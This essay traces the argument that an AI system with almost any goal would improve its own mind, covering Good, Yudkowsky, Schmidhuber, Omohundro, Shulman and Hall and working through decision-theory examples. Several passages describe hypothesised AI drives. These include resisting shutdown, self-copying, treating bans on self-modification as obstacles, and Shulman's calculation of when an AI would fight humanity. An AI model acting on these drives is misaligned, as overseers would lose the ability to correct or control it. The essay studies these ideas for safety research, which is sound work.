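# Why an AI with almost any goal was expected to improve its own mind: the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom and their critics

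## The claim and the ideas it drew on, 1944 to 2003

Many writers on artificial intelligence expect that a sufficiently capable AI system, whatever its designers built it to do, would try to make itself smarter. A system that reasons better is usually better at achieving its goals, so a system that can notice this and act on it has a reason to improve its own reasoning, even if it has no ambition, curiosity or other human trait. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that any rational system will want to improve itself. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as "cognitive enhancement", one of several goals that help with almost any other goal. If they are right, people could predict something important about a future AI without knowing what it is for, and a system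 with a narrow and harmless task might still rewrite itself in ways nobody requested.

Omohundro illustrated the idea with a chess program whose only measure of success is the total number of games it wins. Suppose that it can also inspect and edit its own code, that it has 1,000 games left to play, and that it wins half of its games. A better search algorithm (the part of the program that looks ahead through possible moves) would raise its share of wins to 60%, but writing and testing the new code would take the time of 20 games. The program can expect 500 wins if it leaves its code alone and 588 (60% of the remaining 980) if it makes the change. Its goal of winning games gives it a reason to make the change, even though nobody told it to value good algorithms. With only 50 games left, however, the same change would lower its expected wins from 25 to 18.

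Winning games is the program's *final goal*, which it wants for its own sake. A better search algorithm is an *instrumental goal*, which it wants only because it helps achieve something else. Saying that an agent "wants" a result means that it ranks its options by that result, and doesn't imply feeling. An instrumental goal that serves a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, as money does for people, is a *convergent instrumental goal*.

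*Cognitive enhancement* is any change to an agent's algorithms, hardware, knowledge or rationality that makes it reason, learn or decide better. The chess program's new search method is a change of algorithm. The program could also run on a faster processor or acquire a library of solved endgames. Improving its rationality means making its beliefs and preferences fit together better. For example, a program might overrate its chances after every capture and trade its pieces away as a result, and a faster processor would not fix that.

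### Expected utility, and a gap in the argument

The chess program compared 500 wins with 588. The general form of that comparison is *expected utility*, the value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability and added up. For an action a and possible states of the world s₁, s₂ and so on,

EU(a) = Σᵢ P(sᵢ) · U(a, sᵢ)

where P(sᵢ) is the probability that the agent gives to a state and U(a, sᵢ) is the value to the agent of taking the action in that state. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), for gambles with known odds. The statistician Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to choices where the agent has nothing to go on but its own degrees of belief. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey a few rules of coherence, there is a set of probabilities and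 a scale of value for which the agent always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. This is a conditional result. Whether a machine that somebody actually builds will have preferences of that sort is a separate matter, and a contested one.

The formula also shows how a better mind would help an agent without changing U, its scale of value. More knowledge would make the probabilities in the sum more accurate, better algorithms would let the agent find actions it would otherwise miss, and faster hardware would let it finish the comparison before the chance to act had passed.

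All of this supports what may be called the *usefulness claim*, that better cognition would raise the chance of achieving most final goals. The *pursuit claim* is stronger: most capable agents will in fact seek better cognition. It is easy to infer the second from the first without noticing the gap. Bostrom does so with the word "implying" in his statement of his thesis, and the philosopher David Thorstad later built a criticism on that gap. A sharper memory would help nearly everyone with nearly everything, but few people organise their lives around getting one. The chess program might be unable to edit its code or to predict that an edit would help, or the edit might take too many resources. The way it chooses might also rule out such edits. An ordinary chess engine picks from a list of legal moves, which does not include changing its own source code.

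### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The best-known precursor of the claim is I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which addresses what machines could do but not what they would want. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, Good (1959) remarked that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an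 intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The step from "could design" to "there would be an explosion" requires someone or something that wants the better machines. In Good's writings, it is people who want them. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, pictured researchers who educate a machine, teach it how it is built, and then ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

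Good considered the machine's own motives twice, and both times his worry was the opposite of the later claim. In 1962 he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. In 1965 he made the same point with a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good thought this difficulty could be overcome, since the machine could instead improve itself gradually, "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment. He assumed that a selfish machine would accept this, but he gave no argument that machines in general would seek to improve themselves. Omohundro quoted the 1965 passage near the start of his 2007 talk and went on to give a reason why they would.

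### Why free information is worth having

Good came closer to explaining the motive in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), a three-page note that was not about machines. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell sets out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. You can work out the probability that Eclipse wins given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given everything you know. If a probability is just a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, both numbers are correct. The puzzle is why everybody prefers to base the bet on the second.

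Good's answer was that a better-informed choice has an expected utility at least as high, provided that the information costs nothing. Let the agent choose among actions aⱼ, and let it have the option of first making an observation with possible results eₖ. If it decides at once, it can expect

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(sᵢ) U(aⱼ, sᵢ)

If it looks first, and then takes whichever action is best in the light of the result, it can expect

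Σₖ P(eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(sᵢ | eₖ) U(aⱼ, sᵢ)

By Bayes's theorem, P(eₖ) P(sᵢ | eₖ) equals P(sᵢ) P(eₖ | sᵢ). Write f(j, k) for Σᵢ P(sᵢ) P(eₖ | sᵢ) U(aⱼ, sᵢ), which is the contribution that action j makes to expected utility through result k. Looking first is then worth Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). Deciding at once is worth maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k), because in any given state the probabilities of the possible results add up to 1. The two expressions differ only in the order of adding and maximising, and

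Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left-hand side is at least as large as the right because it lets the agent choose the best action for each result, which can be the same action every time, while the right-hand side commits the agent to one action for every result. The two sides are equal only when a single action is at least as good as any other whatever the observation shows. The difference between them is the *value of information*, which is how much better the agent expects to do by deciding with a piece of information than without it.

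For example, an agent must choose between plan A, which yields 10 if the world is in state 1, and plan B, which yields 10 if it is in state 2. Each plan yields nothing otherwise. The agent gives state 1 a probability of 0.6, so without any test it picks plan A and expects 6.

Suppose the agent can take a free test that correctly identifies the state 80% of the time. The test will indicate state 1 with probability 0.56 (0.6 × 0.8 plus 0.4 × 0.2). The probability of state 1 then rises to about 0.86, and plan A is worth about 8.6. The test will indicate state 2 with probability 0.44. The probability of state 2 is then about 0.73, so the agent switches to plan B, worth about 7.3. Weighted by the probability of each result, the agent's expected value is exactly 8, which is 2 more than it could expect without the test.

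A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because it never shifts the agent's beliefs far enough to make another plan better. If the test points to state 1, the agent keeps plan A. If it points to state 2, the two states become equally likely and plans A and B are worth 5 each, so the agent has no reason to switch. It expects 6 with or without the test.

| Test | Expected payoff if the test is free | Value of the information | Expected payoff if the test costs 3 |
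|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – | – |
| 60% accurate | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 80% accurate | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Always right | 10 | 4 | 7 |

At a price of 3, the 80% test is not worth buying, because it leaves the agent with 5, and the agent could have had 6 without it. The test would have to be more than 90% accurate to be worth the price. Good's theorem covers only free information. When information has a price, whether it is worth buying depends on the numbers.

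The theorem was not entirely new, and Good did not claim it was. Savage had proved a form of it in 1954. Torsell traces a closely related argument to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports a version in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, later extended the result to evidence that makes a proposition more likely without making it certain.

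The theorem also has assumptions, and Skyrms lists them with examples of how they can fail. The observation must not disturb what it measures, as it does when Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, makes sure that a crucial match is dry by lighting it. The agent must expect to respond sensibly to what it learns, so the theorem does not cover a prisoner who believes his captor is about to make him draw the opposite conclusion from every result. And the agent must evaluate its actions in Savage's way. On a rival view, *evidential decision theory*, an action is as good as the news that one has taken it. Skyrms describes an agent who follows this theory and can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. The closed box holds a million if a reliable predictor expected her to take it alone. She will refuse a free look inside it, because she knows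 that after looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and that would be bad news about the million.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes further and calls Good's conclusion clearly false as it stands. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the result does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least under existing theories of how such agents should choose. Most of these exceptions are fairly special, and none applies to a chess program with a free endgame library. The more serious limits for the argument about self-improvement are ordinary: acquiring information takes resources, and information that cannot change a decision has no value.

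### Thinking harder is not the same as finding out

Good's theorem concerns knowledge, and it does not explain the value of the better search algorithm that the chess program was looking for. The agent in the theorem already works out every consequence of its evidence, instantly and without effort. Because chess has fixed rules and no hidden pieces, the rules and the position on the board determine which moves win against any defence. Good's ideal agent would know those moves immediately and gain nothing from further thought. A better algorithm is valuable to real programs only because they cannot finish the calculation.

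Good wrote in 1965 that the "principle of rationality" recommends maximising expected utility, but that one must also allow for the expected cost of handling information, "including theorizing". He used the name *dynamic probability* for probabilities that change through thought alone. Skyrms showed that the theorem can still hold for such changes if the agent trusts them, meaning that its present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold afterwards. In the worked example, the 80% test moves the probability of state 1 from 0.6 to either 0.86 or 0.27, and the average of these, weighted by their likelihood, is 0.6. An hour of thought that moved the agent's beliefs in the same way would be worth the same 2 units. However, Skyrms's argument still treats thinking as free, which it never is for a machine with limited time.

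In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated a computation as an action like any other, except that it changes the agent's own state before it changes anything outside. The *value of computation* is how much better the agent expects the action it would choose after the computation to be than the action it would choose now, judging both by the new estimates, minus the utility lost to the time spent. The agent repeatedly carries out the most valuable computation available, and acts once no computation is worth the time it takes.

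Suppose a chess program is choosing between two moves, with estimated winning chances of 60% and 55%. A deeper search of the second move is equally likely to revise its estimate to 70% or to 40%. If the estimate rises to 70%, the program switches moves and gains 10 percentage points. If it falls to 40%, the program plays the first move, as it would have done anyway. The expected gain from searching is therefore 5 points. The program should search if the time this takes on the clock is worth 2 points, but move immediately if it is worth 6. If the search could only revise the estimate to 58% or 52%, it would be a waste of time, because the program would play the first move either way.

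Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so an agent that had to evaluate every computation before running it would never begin. Russell and Wefald dealt with this regress by approximation. Their agent looks only a short way ahead and estimates what a computation is likely to yield from the results of similar ones.

A deeper search improves one move, but a better search algorithm improves every later move in every later game. The algorithm's value is the sum of those gains minus the effort of writing it, so the program with 1,000 games ahead should rewrite itself and the one with 50 should not. The case for improvement gets stronger as an agent's goal extends further into the future and that future holds more decisions. But the value is also harder to estimate, because the agent has to predict the choices of a program that does not exist yet.

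### Yudkowsky on subgoals that many goals share

The idea that almost any goal might lead to self-improvement was in print some years before Omohundro's talk. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design study for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), has a short section on "convergent subgoals". These are subgoals that serve many different "supergoals", his word for final goals, and that "will pop up even if not designed". His most obvious example was acquiring personal effectiveness, and his list includes self-enhancement and curiosity.

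Yudkowsky argued that an agent with a generic goal system would want the future to contain an effective entity with the same goals, whether or not that entity was itself. One that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do equally well. Self-improvement is merely a simple way to get such an entity, because the agent already has the right goals. Unlike Good's selfish machine, Yudkowsky's generic agent would not object to a successor that kept its goals.

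Yudkowsky also stated exceptions that later critics developed at length. Convergence holds for goal systems in general, but not for all of them. It presumes goals that an agent must keep maintaining or can always satisfy a little further. Some goals are "once-off", meaning that no later event can undo them once they are achieved, so the agent's continued existence then serves no purpose. Other goals contradict the usual subgoal of survival, as when a mind explicitly aims to end itself. Yudkowsky wrote that being shared by many goals gives a subgoal no "magical powers" in any particular system. In the terms used above, he accepted a broad usefulness claim and a hedged version of the pursuit claim.

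Yudkowsky sorted the convergent subgoals into those to work with and those to avoid. He put self-enhancement in the first group, which is striking given what came later, along with curiosity. The second group included preserving the AI's current goals and converting human bodies into computing material. In his view, an AI with good goals would improve itself to serve them, without a separate instruction from its designers. The danger lay in a system whose goals had gone wrong, and the same subgoals could be used to predict what it would do. The section is only a few pages long and contains no formal argument. Yudkowsky was also writing mainly about "seed AI", systems whose designers intend them to modify themselves, so whether an AI built for something else would do so was not his main concern.

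### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist working in Switzerland, treated self-improvement as a design problem. His paper *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

The program runs two processes side by side. One works on the current task, such as playing chess. The other searches systematically through possible proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is the expected total of rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. It searches for a proof that switching to a particular piece of new code now would yield more expected utility than keeping the present code and continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine switches. The new code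 can replace the chess player, the proof searcher, or both.

A machine that accepted any improvement might adopt a small one that prevented a larger one later. Schmidhuber's design instead requires a proof that switching now is better than continuing to search, and that comparison includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. He concluded that every such rewrite is globally optimal, given the machine's initial axioms and utility function. Time spent searching for proofs also counts, because it uses up part of the lifetime over which the machine adds up its rewards.

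The Gödel machine is the most exact statement from this period of when an agent that maximises expected utility should change its own mind. It is weak evidence for the pursuit claim, because Schmidhuber wrote the search for improvements into the initial program. Its standard of proof is also far stricter than anything engineers use. A new search algorithm that won 60% of its test games would not qualify on those results alone, since the machine would need a proof from its axioms that the change would increase expected utility. Such proofs are very hard to find for complicated programs in an uncertain world, and the paper presents a theoretical design with no working system. The machine must also miss some improvements. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named it, showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so a Gödel machine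 will pass over a beneficial rewrite if the benefit can't be proved from its axioms.

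## Omohundro's argument that AI systems will want to improve themselves, 2007 to 2008

Like Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky, Omohundro began with machines whose designers want them to modify themselves. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to create software that writes and optimises its own code. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he said such software was desirable because people are bad at programming. He blamed software errors for an exploded rocket, a series of fatal radiation overdoses and the largest blackout in American history, and he estimated that the average programmer produces about nine lines of working code a day.

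Omohundro defined a self-improving system as one that has formal models of its own program, the logic it reasons in and the hardware it runs on. It can watch itself run and learn from the results, reason about possible changes, and change any part of itself. No such system existed in 2007, although Omohundro knew of at least five groups trying to build one. Later in the same talk, he made the much broader claim that once AI becomes powerful enough, any AI will want to become self-improving.

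Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, began with the claim that AI systems will want to improve themselves. He wrote the paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis in March 2008. His main example was a chess-playing robot. At the conference, the roboticist Ron Arkin had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, replied that even a chess robot could do harm. Unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. This harm would come entirely from the robot's instrumental goals, not from any malice in its final goal. Self-improvement was the first instrumental goal that Omohundro derived.

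### The argument from lasting benefit

Omohundro worded the argument a little differently each time he gave it. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. The system has goals, and it chooses the actions that it expects to serve them best.
2. It can predict the effects of its actions, including effects far in the future.
3. Changing its own software or hardware is one of the actions open to it.
4. Some of these changes would make it better at achieving its goals for the whole of its future, at a cost that it pays only once.
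5. Therefore it will look for such changes and make them.

Premise 1 is close to a definition of an intelligent system, which Omohundro described as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The goal could be anything, and engineers could build the system with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But the definition leaves out many programs that people call AI, including the ordinary chess engine that compares only legal moves. Omohundro told the conference that his conclusions covered every system the other speakers had discussed. He assumed, without separate argument, that those systems would fit the definition once they became powerful enough.

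Premise 2 requires a lot of foresight. The system must predict how its rewritten self would behave, and it must decide whether to look for an improvement before it knows that one exists. Suppose the chess program has 1,000 games left and its work on a better algorithm might fail. Success would still bring 588 expected wins, against 500 for leaving the code alone. Failure would leave 980 games at the old 50% win rate, or 490 expected wins. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 10%, so the program has to estimate that chance to decide whether to begin.

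Premise 3 requires the system's model of the world to include the system itself, as something its choices can change. Permission to edit a file is not enough. An ordinary chess engine, for example, models only the board and the pieces. Omohundro assumed that sufficiently powerful systems would have the option of modifying themselves.

The argument depends most on premise 4. The other premises give an agent with goals, foresight and a wide range of options a reason to do many useful things, but they don't explain why it would choose self-improvement in particular. Self-improvement stands out because its benefits last. In the Stanford talk, Omohundro reasoned that a system that improves itself makes every later action more effective. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote that discovering and installing an improvement uses resources once, while the benefits continue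 over the system's lifetime, so the system gains more the sooner it acts.

How good the bargain is depends on the numbers. Let r be the program's present share of wins, g its share after the change, c the number of games that the change costs, and T the number of games left. The change is worth making if

g(T − c) > rT, that is, if T > gc / (g − r)

The rewrite that raises the share from 50% to 60% and uses up 20 games is worthwhile only if the program has more than 120 games left. If the same effort raised the share only to 51%, the program would need more than 1,020 games left, so with 1,000 left the rewrite is not worthwhile.

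Omohundro said that an improved system would perform better "forever". For an agent with an endless future that cared equally about all of it, any lasting improvement would eventually outweigh any finite loss. But many AI systems discount the future, giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Suppose the program will play forever but counts each game for 99% as much as the one before. Leaving the code alone is then worth 50 (0.5 divided by 0.01), while making the rewrite is worth only about 49, because the 20 lost games come first, when wins count most. If each game counts for 99.9% as much as the one before, leaving the code alone is worth 500 and making the rewrite is worth about 588, so the program should make the rewrite.

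Improving itself is also worth less to a program if someone else will soon make the same improvement. Suppose the program has 1,000 games left, values later wins as much as earlier ones, and knows its programmers will install the better algorithm after the next 100 games. It can expect 590 wins if it waits (50 from the first 100 games and 540 from the other 900), compared with 588 if it does the work itself.

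The chess robot suits Omohundro's argument well because its goal is to win as many games as possible, so every future game counts. A robot that cared only about its next game would gain from a better algorithm only if it could write one before the game began. Whether premise 4 holds therefore depends on an agent's goals and circumstances as well as its mind. Even when it does hold, the conclusion follows only if spending time and resources on self-improvement serves the agent's goals better than spending them on anything else.

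### Why the system would study itself first

A system that changes itself can also do itself lasting harm. A botched rewrite might leave the chess program unable to play. A subtler mistake might leave it highly capable but with a different goal, and it would then behave badly, by the standard of its present goal, for its entire future. Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books and acquires, through some mutation or a malicious suggestion, the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than failing to achieve it.

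He concluded that almost every system would have a strong drive to model itself carefully before it changed anything. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chess program's rewrite will break it, so that it never wins again. Its expected wins from the rewrite fall from 588 to 470, so it does better to leave its code alone. Now suppose it can use the time of another 10 games to study its code, which cuts the risk to 2%. It can then expect about 570 wins (98% of 60% of 970), so the study is well worth the 10 games. Knowledge of its own workings is valuable to the program because it can change what the program should do, which is the reason Good gave for the value of information in general.

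It is less clear how much a system needs to know about itself. Omohundro wrote that a complete redesign would require a precise model of the system's current design, especially its utility function. Engineers often improve systems with less knowledge than that. A chess program that can test new code on a copy of itself, and return to the old version if the copy loses, can improve with only a poor model of why the new code works. Such tests give weaker protection against a change of goals, because a program with a new goal might play the same chess during the test.

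A self-improving system also needs to understand its own goals, which its designers may have encoded implicitly in a complicated algorithm. The system can foresee that its later versions will modify themselves too, and they can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear. Omohundro went on to argue that self-improving systems would write their goals down as explicit utility functions and become increasingly rational, a further claim that has its own critics.

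Omohundro also allowed a few exceptions to the rule that a system will keep its goals as they are. He credited one to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may gain by changing itself to value revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and letting its opponents see the change. If this deters them, the change serves the agent's original goals.

### Efficiency and the balance of parts

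Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, pictured a rational system as a device that converts resources into expected utility. The resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). A system can get more utility from the same resources by doing its tasks with less waste, and Omohundro called the tendency to do this the *efficiency drive*. It leads a system to improve its algorithms, its data compression and its compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. He expected such systems to find tricks too complicated for human programmers to bother with, such as keeping data compressed in main memory and unpacking it only in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor.

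In software, saving one resource often means using more of another. Omohundro explained at Stanford that a program can compute each answer when it needs it, which takes little space but a lot of time, or look up every answer in a giant table, which takes very little time but an enormous amount of space. Most useful designs lie between these extremes, and each extra unit of space generally saves less time than the one before.

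His rule for dividing a limited resource among the parts of a system is the *resource balance principle*. At the best division, a little more of the resource would add the same expected utility whichever part received it. Omohundro derived it for two programs that share a fixed amount of space S. If one program gets x and the other gets S − x, and their running times are T₁ and T₂, the total running time is T₁(x) + T₂(S − x). At the minimum its derivative is zero, so

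T₁′(x) = T₂′(S − x)

A little more space would then speed up either program by the same amount. If one program would gain more, it should get some of the other's space.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. Suppose that the chess program has a budget of 8 units to divide between memory and processing, and that each successive unit adds the following number of wins over the rest of its games:

| Unit | Extra wins from memory | Extra wins from processing |
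|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 | 60 |
| 2nd | 30 | 50 |
| 3rd | 20 | 40 |
| 4th | 10 | 30 |
| 5th | 5 | 20 |
| 6th | 2 | 10 |

An even split yields 100 extra wins from memory and 180 from processing, or 280 in all. But the fourth unit of memory adds only 10 wins, while a fifth unit of processing would add 20, so moving one unit from memory to processing raises the total to 290 without the program acquiring anything new. The last unit on each side now adds 20 wins, and any further move would lose 10, so the system is in balance. The table also shows that new hardware would be worth 10 wins to the program, whether it added the ninth unit to memory or to processing.

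Omohundro applied the principle to the size of an animal's heart relative to its lungs, the number of processors a machine should have, and the memories it should keep. A system should store in full anything it has learned about tigers that might save its life, but it can compress or forget an experience that will never matter again. He also applied the principle to dividing time between acting and thinking about how to act, using the same stopping rule as Russell and Wefald.

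Omohundro expected energy to be the main limit on a system that could redesign its hardware down to the atom. Landauer's principle holds that erasing a bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A computation that can run backwards doesn't have to erase its intermediate results, so an efficient system would have a reason to compute that way.

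The balance principle assumes diminishing returns, which some resources do not have. If a library of endgames is useless until all of it fits into memory, the first few units of memory add nothing, and a program that tried moving one unit at a time would never discover that moving many at once would help. Also, a part whose first unit adds too little should get nothing, in which case the rates will not be equal. A more practical difficulty is that the program must first obtain the numbers in the table. Omohundro answered that a system could use machine learning to estimate how well its algorithms and memory perform, which gives it another reason to study itself.

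### What a drive is, and what can stop it

*The Basic AI Drives* defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The word does not imply an urge or a feeling, although Omohundro's talks describe systems that "feel" pressure to improve. At the Summit, Omohundro said that a system whose top-level goals contradict a drive does not have to follow it, but that not following it has an economic cost.

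The chess program with 1,000 games left would win 88 more of them if it rewrote its code. Its designers could counteract the drive to improve itself by making it value its original code more than 88 wins. With 10,000 games left, however, the rewrite would gain it 988 wins, and the same preference for its original code would be far too weak. A designer who relies on such preferences therefore needs to know how much the system stands to gain.

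With the phrase "unless explicitly counteracted", Omohundro conceded that self-improvement is a default which designers can override through their choice of goals. The pursuit claim is therefore weaker than the claim that any AI will want to improve itself. It still puts the burden on designers, because on Omohundro's view the drive appears if they do nothing. This is contestable, since a system may fail to seek improvement because its way of choosing never takes self-modification into account, in which case there was no tendency to counteract. Omohundro did not think that designers could rely on forbidding self-modification, because a capable system whose goals favoured a change would treat the prohibition as a problem to solve.

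Some goals conflict directly with the drive to self-improve. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a reference page from an online forum on rationality and AI, mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and another that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. It also describes two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker one might decide to destroy itself and leave everything to the stronger one. As with Yudkowsky's visitor from Aldebaran, a better mind could pursue the weaker AI's goals without the weaker AI improving its own.

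Omohundro's list of drives changed between his two papers. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, he named four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity, by which he meant a tendency to look for new ways of increasing utility. He left self-improvement off the list because the whole paper was about self-improving systems. *The Basic AI Drives* starts with self-modelling and self-improvement, followed by clear goals, rational behaviour, protection of the utility function, self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources. It does not list creativity separately. In the 2013 restatement, self-improvement comes last, as the complete redesign that the other drives lead to.

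Omohundro's argument is easier to defend in the order he gave it in 2008. At the Summit, he had said that any rational system will want to improve itself, and also that AI systems will become rational because self-improvement removes their irrationalities. Together these claims are nearly circular, because a system must already be rational to want the process that makes it rational. In the later paper, he avoided this by starting from systems that merely seek goals. Such a system can see that a change would help it even if its preferences are not perfectly consistent.

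### Shulman on conflict and Hall on lone machines

Shulman's comments led Omohundro to add material to the 2008 paper. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) asked whether the drives would lead an AI indifferent to human beings to start a conflict with them. He argued that the drives are less threatening when the AI could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to win, and it also has less reason to fight, because cooperation may offer it more.

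In symbols, let S be the utility to the AI of successful aggression, F the utility of failed aggression, C the expected utility of cooperation, and p the probability that aggression would succeed. The AI does better by attacking only if

pS + (1 − p)F > C

If success is worth 100, failure 0 and cooperation 60, the AI needs a better than 60% chance of success for trying to win to be worth more than cooperating. If people could satisfy its demands so easily that cooperation was worth 95 to it, the threshold would rise to 95%. Shulman therefore suggested that, if nobody can make robustly safe AI, developers might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands are easy to satisfy. People could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI would get by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

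Shulman accepts the drive to self-improvement but questions how dangerous its consequences would be. Self-improvement also makes his argument less reassuring, because a system that becomes more capable raises its own chance of success. With the first set of numbers, an AI with a 30% chance of winning should cooperate, but it would lose that reason to cooperate if it could improve itself until its chance was 90%.

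The engineer J. Storrs Hall had a different doubt, about whether a machine working alone could keep improving itself. His paper *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) came out two days before Omohundro's Summit talk, so it was not a reply to him. It examined what AI researchers called the *bootstrap fallacy*, the supposed mistake of believing that a machine could improve itself without limit. The label reflected decades of failure. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted, appeared to work well at first and then stalled.

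Hall considered inductive bias as one explanation. A program that learns quickly has to start with strong assumptions about what to look for, which also restrict what it can ever find. This bears on Omohundro's second premise as well as his fourth. A system judges possible changes to itself by its present methods, so it may overlook improvements that those methods cannot recognise.

Hall argued that unlimited improvement is possible. His main example was science, which seems to have no limit even though individual scientists do. A single researcher can become set in mistaken ways, but a community tries many different biases and eventually finds one that fits. Hall concluded that self-improvement could compound without limit only once there was a community of human-level AIs working at the standard of research scientists. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than others feared. He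 also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction looks wrong now, because programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems could do well.

The need for a community may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Hall himself wrote that people who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could also build one that emulates the scientific community. A lone system with enough hardware could then run many simulated researchers at once. They would need to differ, however, because a thousand copies with the same bias could all get stuck at the same point.

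Hall's doubts count more against Good's intelligence explosion than against Omohundro's argument. An explosion requires a long series of improvements, each making the next one possible, whereas Omohundro's argument requires only some improvement that is worth the resources it takes. Hall distinguished processing speed from the ability to learn. He calculated that ten years of progress in hardware would let the software of a human-level AI run 1,000 times as fast for the same money, so that it could read an average book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. Its ability to learn might still have the same limit, but the faster hardware would be well worth having for a system with almost any long-term goal.

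## Whether self-improvement makes an agent fully rational, 2007 to 2026

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to seek consistent beliefs and preferences as well as better algorithms and hardware. He headed a section of his published paper "AIs will want to be rational" (Omohundro 2008). He had earlier said at the Singularity Summit that self-improvement would turn a system of any original design into an agent that maximises expected utility. Economists have long used this agent as a model of people, although behavioural economists have found many ways people differ from it. Omohundro thought the model would describe AI systems much better than people.

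The claim predicts where self-improvement ends: with a system that has one consistent scale of value and one consistent set of probabilities.

Economists usually derive expected utility from a list of axioms about rational choice. Omohundro saw no reason why an AI with a complicated history should obey them, so he argued from wasted resources instead. He defined a *vulnerability* as anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards, and he claimed that an agent with no vulnerabilities must act as an expected-utility maximiser. This is a *coherence argument*, an argument that an agent must maximise expected utility or be open to sure losses.

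### Money pumps and Dutch books

The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 coin to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C and 30 coins, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Coins left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and 1 coin | B | 29 |
| 2 | B and 1 coin | A | 28 |
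| 3 | A and 1 coin | C | 27 |

The agent preferred each new item to the one it gave up, yet it now has C again and 3 fewer coins. After 30 trades it will have C and no money. A *money pump* is a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off.

An agent with circular preferences can waste resources even without a trader to exploit it. Omohundro described someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley, and who therefore drives in circles, burning fuel. He also recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month.

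Inconsistent beliefs can cause sure losses too. Suppose an agent gives each of the two horses in a race a 60% chance of winning. It will think 6 coins a fair price for a ticket on either horse that pays 10 if that horse wins. If it buys both tickets, it pays 12 coins and gets back 10 whichever horse wins. This is a *Dutch book*, which Omohundro called a "Dutch bet".

The money pump above works only because the agent considers one trade at a time. Suppose instead that it knows all three offers are coming, and that refusing one ends the sequence. It can foresee that if it holds A, it will pay to swap A for C and finish with 27 coins. It would rather keep B, so it makes the first trade, refuses the second, and ends up with B and 29 coins, which it prefers to what it had at the start. Its preferences are still circular, but it has avoided the sure loss. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson and others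 have designed more complex sequences that impose a sure loss even on agents with foresight, but these need further assumptions about how the agent plans.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

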